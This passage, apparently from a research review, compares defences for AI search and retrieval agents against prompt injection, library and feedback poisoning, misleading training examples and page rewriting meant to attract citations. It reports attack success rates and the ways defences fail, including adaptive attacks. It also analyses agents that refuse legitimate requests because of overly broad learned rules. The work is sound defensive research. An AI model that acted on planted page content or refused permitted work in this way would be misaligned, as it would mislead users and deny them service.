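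Both repairs helped considerably, and the original injection still failed in all 60 attempts in every condition. Neither repair is clearly better, since the gap on Nemotron is only three requests out of 50 and the order reverses on gpt-oss-120b. The breadth test is more practical in that nobody has to supply an example, and it covers more variations. Nemotron completed the request to add several people in eight of ten runs with the breadth test and in three of ten with a single matched example.

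The remaining refusals don't seem to come mainly from broad rules. Over ten Nemotron runs, the breadth test left 15 rules unchanged, narrowed nine and failed to narrow one. The agent still fell short on legitimate requests in five runs. Only one run contained the rule that stayed broad, so in at least four of those five the agent had only rules that had passed the test.

The test may have missed some broad rules, but Noor and Jiang also saw agents refuse requests that closely resembled the attack, even when a rule expressly allowed them. A narrow rule is harder to apply than a broad one because the agent has to work out whether an instruction came from the user or from a document, while the rule's description of the attack draws attention to the action itself. The researchers suggest that gpt-oss-120b may be worse at making this distinction, but they did not test this.

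A stronger check would measure what the agent does with a rule in its prompt. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, propose such a check for agents in general. Their system adds a new lesson temporarily, runs the agent with and without it, and stores the lesson only if

$$\hat{G}\ge\eta,\qquad \hat{P}_{\mathrm{fail}}\le\delta,\qquad \hat{D}_{\mathrm{reg}}\le\beta$$

The first quantity is the average gain on tasks where the lesson should help. The second is the share of deliberately chosen counterexamples on which the lesson does harm or lacks its expected effect, and the third is the average loss on tasks the agent could already do. The operator chooses the limits η, δ and β. If a lesson helps in general but fails in a distinct group of cases, the system narrows it once and tests it again.

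With this check, the rate of harmful stored updates was 3.6%. Tang and colleagues also found that broad, vague lessons did more damage outside their original case than specific ones, and that narrowing some of the broad ones removed much of the harm while keeping the benefit. But their method uses only test cases whose outcomes a program or another outside check can verify. It is easy to verify that an agent booked the right flight, but usually hard to verify that it was right to distrust a page.

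### Corrupted feedback and misleading successes

An attacker might also interfere with the feedback that a library learns from. Choi and colleagues tested this on their guard, Membrane, with an attacker who could not edit the library but could mislabel up to 20% of requests during learning.

In one test, the attacker tried to get harmful requests accepted, and the attack success rate rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%. In a separate test, the attacker tried to get harmless requests refused, and false refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. Neither figure rose at a poisoning rate of 10%. Membrane retrieved the poisoned entries in fewer than 8% of cases, and its relevance check then removed over a third of those.

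As with SED, it was easier to make the guard too strict than too lenient. Even the attempt to get harmful requests accepted raised false refusals from 5.0% to 9.2%. When Choi and colleagues let the attacker write entries directly into the library, false refusals reached 32.1%, but ASR still did not exceed 2.5%. Giving unvetted entries a tenth of the normal weight reduced false refusals to 10.8%. At that weight the guard never retrieved the poisoned entries, so a genuine new lesson would presumably also have little influence until someone vetted it.

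Correctly labelled examples can still corrupt learned guidance if they are unrepresentative. In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) supplied agents with examples in which an unusual method gave the right answer but would fail on most ordinary problems. The agents turned these successes into general rules. A GPT-4o agent that learned from ordinary experience scored 91.4% on maths problems and 87.1% on medical questions. After learning from the misleading examples, it scored 40.3% and 42.9%. One agent learned always to favour the diagnosis with the worst possible consequences, so it answered dengue fever when the correct answer was chikungunya, a less dangerous disease.

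Screening for false or harmful content gave limited protection because each example was correct in its own setting. On the maths problems, a model that audited the material reduced the attack success rate from 59.1% to 40.3%, but it reduced the rate for four other memory attacks to below 15%. Having the agent search for more varied cases before writing a rule reduced the rate on the maths problems to 37.4%, and a debate between several agents reduced it to 28.9%. When the agent kept the raw examples without summarising them, the rate was 47.1%, so writing general rules caused only part of the damage.

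The attack had little effect when most examples in a learning batch were ordinary. This may explain why Wang and colleagues needed a high share of misleading cases while Noor and Jiang needed a single episode, since SED writes rules from each harmful episode separately, with no ordinary cases alongside it. TFSG's batches of successes and failures should offer some similar protection.

### Should a source-use library keep learning?

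Li and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could corrupt TFSG's library or whether it could safely learn during use. The answers below are inferences from results on other systems.

Freezing the library before deployment blocks the attack route Noor and Jiang exploited, because nothing an attacker publishes afterwards can add or widen a rule. The operator can also test the whole library before using it. But the library then gains no rules for new forms of manipulation, and any broad rules already in it remain. Those broad rules matter more for TFSG than for Membrane because TFSG puts every rule in every prompt, so one bad rule could affect any question.

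A library that kept learning might be easier to poison than SED. Newer models stopped the attack on SED by ignoring the planted instruction, but the undefended models in Li and colleagues' study readily cited polished pages. A dishonest publisher could therefore easily create failures for the library to learn from. If the manipulated pages looked like a competitor's honest ones, the resulting rule could exclude the competitor.

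Learning in use also requires labels that are not available in deployment. This is a problem even for SED, whose judge has access to a log of the agent's actions. According to Noor and Jiang, the released AgentDojo code for SED uses the benchmark's own security checker to select what to learn from, so they had to switch to the judge to imitate real use. If SED's published ASR of 0.42% came from that code, it depended on information that a deployed agent wouldn't have.

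A judge of web pages would have much less information to work with, and even a fairly accurate one could flag more good pages than manipulated ones. Suppose one page in 100 is manipulated, and the judge flags 90% of manipulated pages and 5% of good ones. Among 1,000 pages, it would correctly flag nine and wrongly flag about 50. A library that learned from these flags would mostly learn to reject good pages.

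Some labels do arrive later. Once someone confirms that a customer-service number is fake, every page that promoted it becomes a known bad example. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a safety filter that finds its own failures in live traffic with very little human confirmation, although it learns through retraining rather than by writing rules.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026) takes a more cautious approach to updating a filter that uses written categories. New attacks or errors can start an investigation but never change the active policy automatically. A stronger model labels live examples without seeing the filter's decision. Independent reviewers then check the disagreements and a sample of the agreements, and proposed changes have to pass a test on separate examples. Reviewers could check for false claims or planted commands this way, but they would struggle with an accurate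 page that someone has polished to get it cited.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the library fixed in use and rebuild it from time to time. The operator could get reliable labels for each rebuild by running current GEO tools on fresh pages. They could then release the new library only if it does better than the old one on questions set aside for testing. This process would still miss GEO methods that the operator can't reproduce.

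The good pages in such a test should include ordinary commercial ones. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of GEO research, warns that an overly strict filter against promotion may penalise small publishers that legitimately describe their own products. If the good pages came only from laboratories and consumer magazines, a rule that rejected every maker of filter jugs could pass the test.

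## What can written guidance not do, and what works outside the prompt?

Testing and regular rebuilding can remove bad rules from a library, but the model still reads the library as text alongside the pages it has to judge. This leaves four limits. The model may not follow the guidance, the guidance shares a prompt with the pages, an accurate page doesn't reveal its publisher's intent, and attackers can adapt. Other defences act before or around the prompt, but they have limits too.

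### Advice in the same prompt as the pages

Nothing forces a model to follow a rule in its prompt, and models often act on sources they have just rated as unreliable. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) planted pages with false answers and told models to be sceptical of retrieved text. The instruction lowered the average attack success rate from 73.7% to 70.5% in Mistral-7B, a small older model, and from 72.9% to 19.5% in GPT-5.2. The lack of enforcement therefore matters much less for newer models. An operator can also have code delete rejected pages so that the answering model doesn't have to ignore them, but some model still has to read the pages to judge them.

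Guidance and retrieved pages reach the model as one sequence of text. In TFSG's final prompt, the search results and the rules are fields of the same data structure, with the results first, and the model can identify the operator's part only from labels and wording. This is most dangerous when a page contains commands. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* advises engines to separate instructions from retrieved content and limit the authority they give to documents. A page rewritten to attract citations contains no commands, so the model is less likely to mistake it for guidance, but the page's wording can still affect how the model judges it.

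Adding more judges doesn't help much if they all read the same text. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies answer from the same documents and vote. Agreement reached 0.96 out of 1 in conditions where nearly 99% of attacks succeeded. They conclude that independence comes from separating the evidence, not from using different companies' models. They also describe Cordon-MAS, a system in which the model that writes the answer never sees the retrieved pages. One agent turns the pages into records of claims, another checks the claims against each other, and the writer receives only those that pass. This should remove much of the presentation that GEO tools alter, although the first agent still decides which claims to extract. Cordon-MAS takes three or four model calls in sequence.

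Attackers can also adapt. Mohanty and colleagues' layered defence cut the success rate of a fixed attack from 79% to 1%, but when the attacker took the defence into account, 62% of attacks succeeded, compared with 56% with no defence. An operator can respond by rebuilding the library or by adding a defence that is guaranteed, within limits, to hold whatever the attacker writes.

### When every sentence is true

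Suppose the shop's page already gave an accurate removal rate for lead and named the laboratory that measured it, but halfway down. The shop pays someone to move both facts to the top and cut the padding. An honest shop and one that hopes to crowd out an unfavourable comparison could order the same edit. The resulting pages would be identical, so no rule could be used to tell them apart.

Li and colleagues cite *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* for the view that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent. The survey itself draws the line elsewhere. It treats the two as sharing a channel, since both change the text that the engine reads, and *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* proposes four tests for legitimate optimisation, none of which requires reading the publisher's mind:

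- The facts and qualifications remain true.
- Readers can verify the statistics, reviews and references.
- The page informs the user and contains no hidden commands to the model.
- The page discloses its commercial interest and doesn't invent faults in competitors.

These tests narrow the problem, but a model that has only the retrieved pages can't apply most of them. It would need the earlier version of a page to see whether the facts had changed, and another search to verify a reference. The shop's edited page could pass all four tests, yet a citation of it would count as a successful attack in GEO-DefenseBench. Some of the benchmark's own pages might fail the tests, because one of its seven tools uses the methods from *GEO*. According to the survey, those methods can add statistics and references without a strong check that they are true.

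A defender can aim to reduce undue influence, which may not require identifying intent. If an answer recommends the shop's jug mainly because its page is the easiest to quote, the reader is worse off whatever the shop intended. A rule can require a second source for performance claims, or require the model to attribute them to the seller, and it can apply equally to honest and dishonest shops.

The hard part is then deciding what counts as undue influence. One sensible standard is the influence the page would have had before the rewrite, but an operator rarely has the earlier version. Other standards require choosing who deserves to be visible. A strict filter puts small publishers at risk, but the survey notes that a permissive one favours those who can publish in bulk. It therefore recommends judging defences by source diversity and their effect on competition as well as by false positives.

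### When manipulation is rare

A rule against undue influence will make a model reject some good pages. When manipulation is rare, these mistakes can outnumber the correct rejections, as they can for a judge that labels pages for a library. Suppose a model following such a rule rejects 80% of manipulated pages and 5% of good ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 pages.

| Manipulated pages | Manipulated pages rejected | Good pages rejected | Correct rejections (%) |
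|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64 |
| 59 | 47 | 47 | 50 |
| 5 | 4 | 50 | 7 |

The model is equally good at telling pages apart in every row, and only the mix of pages changes. If *p* is the share of manipulated pages, *s* the share of those that the model rejects and *f* the share of good pages that it rejects, then

$$\text{correct rejections} = \frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

The first row has the same mix as GEO-DefenseBench, where each test has one rewritten page among ten. TFSG's results therefore apply when a tenth of search results are manipulated. If fewer were manipulated, a larger share of its rejections would be wrong. Even at a tenth, only 15 of the perplexity filter's 267 flags in Li and colleagues' test were correct (just under 6%), whereas flagging pages at random would have been correct 10% of the time.

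If five in every 1,000 pages are manipulated, at least half the rejections would be correct only if the model rejected no more than about 0.4% of good pages. To be 95% confident that a library meets this standard, an operator would need to test roughly 750 independent good pages and find no wrong rejections.

However, many wrong rejections may do little harm. With five good pages in the prompt, a 5% rejection rate removes at least one page from about 23% of answers, but the remaining pages often cover the same points. TFSG's fallback option and coverage policies should reduce the harm further. The share of manipulated pages probably varies by topic. More publishers have a stake in which filter jug people buy than in the boiling point of lead, so an operator could use stricter rules for shopping questions.

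### Training a reranker on before-and-after pairs

An operator rarely has the earlier version of a page, but a researcher who runs a GEO tool does. Li and colleagues use these earlier versions to train Shield Reranker. They start with Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, a small open model that scores a page by how probable "yes" is compared with "no" as the answer to whether the page meets the requirements of the search. They freeze the model's weights and train a LoRA adapter, which is a small set of additional weights.

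Li and colleagues trained the reranker on two kinds of preference. The first ranks the original page above its rewritten version. Both have the same subject and publisher, so the difference comes from the rewriting. The second ranks another good page on the same question above the rewritten version, and was added to stop the reranker from learning quirks of the particular pairs.

They convert the scores *s* of the candidate pages into probabilities and measure how training changes each page's probability:

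$$\pi(d)=\frac{e^{s(d)}}{\sum_{d'}e^{s(d')}},\qquad r(d)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(d)}{\pi_0(d)}$$

Here π₀ comes from the original reranker and π_θ from the trained one. A positive *r* means that training has promoted the page. For a preferred page *d_w* and a less preferred one *d_l*, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(d_w)-r(d_l)\,]\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. At the start, training has changed nothing, so both values of *r* are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose training then raises the original page's score by 1 and lowers the rewritten page's by 3. The sums in the two probabilities cancel, the difference in *r* is 4, and the loss falls to about 0.51. A difference of 20 would bring it down to about 0.13.

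The loss therefore rewards a change in the right direction, whichever page ends up ahead. A rewritten page that began with a large lead could keep it even after the loss had fallen. A consistency term, the squared difference between the *r* values of the two good pages, discourages the reranker from promoting only one of them. The total loss weights the preference for the original page at 1.10, the preference for the other good page at 0.90, and the consistency term at 0.15.

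Shield Reranker assumes that defenders can run tools like those that attackers use. On GPT-5.5, it gave about as much protection as the TFSG library alone and kept much more of the good evidence. However, it doesn't distinguish honest from malicious use of these tools. If a health charity used one to make an accurate page clearer, that page would tend to move down the ranking too. If it fell out of the top five, the answering model couldn't correct the mistake.

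### Removing groups or counting votes

Several defences rely on the number of bad pages and how similar they are. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, start from the observation that an attacker who plants several documents in support of one false answer tends to produce similar texts. In 862 of 900 cases, all the planted documents that the search retrieved fell into a single group. GuardRAG retrieves ten documents instead of five, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by similarity of meaning. It gives each group of three or more a suspicion score:

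$$S = \text{relevance to the question}\times\log(\text{size}+1)\times\text{compactness}$$

GuardRAG then deletes the group with the highest score. With five planted documents per question, the average attack success rate was between 0.8% and 16.2%, depending on the attack and the dataset. GuardRAG also deleted up to 10% of the good documents. Honest sources that agree could also get a high score, since three laboratories that tested the same jugs to the same standard might publish relevant and very similar pages.

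*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) relies on the same pattern. Its system, RAGDefender, estimates the number of bad passages from how the passages cluster and how many share the same key terms. It then removes that many, starting with those most similar to the others. When planted passages outnumbered genuine ones by four to one, RAGDefender cut the attack success rate against Gemini from 89% to 2%. However, the published formula for simple questions always estimates at least one bad passage, so under it the system would remove at least one passage even from clean results.

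RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) present in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, splits the retrieved passages into small groups and has the model answer from each group separately. In one version, the system counts how many answers contain each keyword, and the model writes the final answer from the frequent keywords without seeing the passages again. If the model reads ten passages one at a time, a bad passage can affect only one of the ten answers.

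This makes it possible to prove, for some questions, that the answer will stay correct whatever an attacker writes, as long as the number of bad passages stays within a set limit. The researchers' main tests allowed one bad passage in ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, they proved this for 38% of questions. With clean passages, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly, compared with 69% for an ordinary pipeline.

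The guarantee requires useful good passages to outnumber bad ones. In Kim and colleagues' test, which had four planted passages for each genuine one, RobustRAG's attack success rate was 69%. The ranking reversed in *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026), which compared simulated versions of RobustRAG and RAGDefender on a collection where planted documents were a small minority. The attack success rate was at most 0.5% with RobustRAG and 7.5% to 12.5% with RAGDefender, which was hardly better than the 8% to 13% with no defence. Which defence looks better therefore depends heavily on how many bad passages the test includes.

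Isolation might also help against GEO. If the model reads each page alone, a polished page can't draw attention away from the others. Li and colleagues discuss RobustRAG but did not test it, so this is only a plausible idea. Voting has a drawback here too, because it can discard a correct minority. If four shops repeat the maker's claim about lead and one laboratory contradicts it, voting would discard the laboratory's finding.

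### Scoring claims and sources

Scoring claims individually would let a model use a shop's price but not its claim about lead. In *ReliableRAG*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model break documents into short statements and rate each one's credibility. Their system then kept the statements that were both credible and relevant. This is finer-grained than TFSG's single label for a whole page, but the credibility score measures whether a statement is free of misinformation, so a true statement slanted in its publisher's favour would probably pass.

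Another approach weights each document by its type of source, regardless of its content. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a fixed number, such as 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government pages, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A blog post with a similarity of 0.8 then scores 0.40, below a government page with a similarity of 0.5, which scores 0.45.

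In a test with ten health questions and 120 documents, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. But the share of deliberately misleading documents fell only from 32% to 28%, and for two questions it rose. The test was favourable because the researchers had correctly labelled the misleading documents as low-reliability, and a misleading document falsely labelled as reliable would escape the penalty.

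Provenance checks act earliest, when a document enters the collection. Patil designed RAGShield for government agencies. Each document comes with a signed record of its source, date and hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the text). RAGShield refuses documents without a valid signature and checks new ones for contradictions with established documents. In a test with 500 genuine passages, 63 attack documents and simulated signatures, no attack succeeded (95% confidence interval up to 1.9%). Signatures alone gave no protection against insiders with valid keys, whose attacks succeeded 8% of the time, the same as with no defence. When insiders altered documents already in the collection, 17.5% of attacks got past the full system.

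Patil also derives that, if attackers can't forge signatures and a share *p* of documents has valid ones, attack success should be at most (1 − *p*) times its level without the defence. This bound seems too optimistic, since an attacker may need only one unsigned document to succeed. Even if it holds, it guarantees almost no reduction in attack success for an AI search engine, because few web pages carry such signatures and *p* would be close to zero.

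The next table compares what each defence requires and how it would probably treat one accurate page that someone has rewritten to attract citations. The last column is an inference from how each defence works, except for Shield Reranker's entry.

| Defence | Main cost | One accurate, rewritten page |
|---|---|---|
| Shield Reranker | Training a small reranker on pages rewritten for the purpose | Usually moves down, whatever the publisher's motive |
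| GuardRAG | Retrieving twice as many documents; no extra model calls | Stays, unless it falls into a larger group |
| RAGDefender | Light computation; over 12 times faster than RobustRAG | Stays, unless it closely resembles other pages |
| RobustRAG | One model call per group of passages, often with another for the final answer | Has one vote, and a true claim found nowhere else may disappear |
| ReliableRAG | Model calls to extract and rate every claim | Passes, because its claims are true |
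| Source scores | Labelling every source and choosing the numbers | Gets the same multiplier as before the rewrite |
| RAGShield | About 6 ms per document and 10 ms per question, plus cooperation from publishers | Gets in if an accepted publisher signs it |

Only Shield Reranker responds to the rewriting itself. The others would treat the shop's page as ordinary evidence or limit its influence for another reason.

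### Five defences against the same false pages

The most direct comparison comes from Zhurekbay and colleagues, who tested five defences against one planted page with a false answer. They used five kinds of attack, six models and three sets of 100 questions, and gave the model five documents for each question. One defence rewords the question before the search. InstructRAG is the sceptical instruction, TrustRAG filters out suspicious documents, and RobustRAG processes documents in isolation and then takes a vote. AstuteRAG has the model reconcile the documents with its own knowledge. The table gives unweighted averages of the published attack success rates, in per cent.

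| Model | None | Reworded question | Sceptical instruction | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.7 | 68.0 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 23.3 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1 | 70.1 | 59.9 | 57.6 | 25.6 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.1 | 71.7 | 40.1 | 57.4 | 18.0 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.2 | 65.5 | 21.3 | 52.7 | 15.7 | 57.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.9 | 69.8 | 19.5 | 56.6 | 21.1 | 8.1 |
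| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 45.8 | 42.3 | 16.5 | 33.3 | 9.0 | 43.2 |
| Average | 68.6 | 64.6 | 38.0 | 52.6 | 18.8 | 36.7 |

RobustRAG gave the best protection on average and helped every model. It protected the three older models much better than the sceptical instruction did. On the three newer ones, the instruction came within eight percentage points of RobustRAG and did slightly better on GPT-5.2. The instruction also doesn't need separate calls. AstuteRAG's results varied most, from being the best defence for GPT-5.2 to making almost no difference to DeepSeek-V4-flash.

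The average attack success rate against RobustRAG was 30.4% on HotpotQA and 13.0% on the other two question sets. HotpotQA questions usually require facts from more than one document, and a model can't easily combine those facts when it reads each document separately. But some of the gap may come from the scoring, which counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the response. That sometimes happened in Dahal and Xiong's HotpotQA test even with no planted passages.

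The comparison also doesn't measure how the defences affect answers to clean questions, so a defence that made a model vague or reluctant to answer would look good. Because every planted page supported a false answer, the ranking may not hold for accurate pages.

### A second test on GEO

*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence against GEO, but mostly against a cruder form of it. The attacks add a passage to a product listing or web page to argue for choosing that product or page. Some passages give step-by-step reasoning that leads to a recommendation, while others imitate customer reviews and disparage named rivals.

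A language model scores each candidate from 0 to 1 on five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, social proof such as "everyone buys this", urgency, comparisons with competitors, and a story that leads to a verdict. If the highest score *m* is at least 0.65, the overall score is at least

$$0.5+0.6\,(m-0.65)$$

The system flags a candidate at 0.55. One score of 0.8 is enough because it gives 0.59, while a score of 0.7 gives only 0.53. The system moves flagged candidates to the bottom of the ranking and records which device triggered the flag, so a seller can see the reason and appeal.

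SCI-Defense detected 89.6% of the reasoning attacks and 96.2% of the fake reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. At those rates, if five pages in every 1,000 were manipulated, only about 28% of its flags would be correct. On a smaller set of 120 searches, paraphrasing or shortening every candidate stopped about as many attacks as SCI-Defense, but 4.0% to 4.5% of honest items lost their place in the top three, compared with 0.6% under SCI-Defense.

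The averages also combine very different results for shopping and ordinary web search. The system caught 97.5% of reasoning attacks and every fake review on Amazon listings, but 50.0% and 77.1% respectively on web passages. It needs one model call per candidate, usually ten per search. One of the researchers is affiliated with a company, TopCited.ai.

Most of these attacks would fail the tests for legitimate optimisation because they invent experiences or attack competitors. When Yu and colleagues tried the rewriting methods from *GEO*, their detector failed on rewrites that merely sounded more assertive. Their results support a check for overt persuasion in shopping search, but a shop that only moved its true figures to the top of the page would probably pass it.
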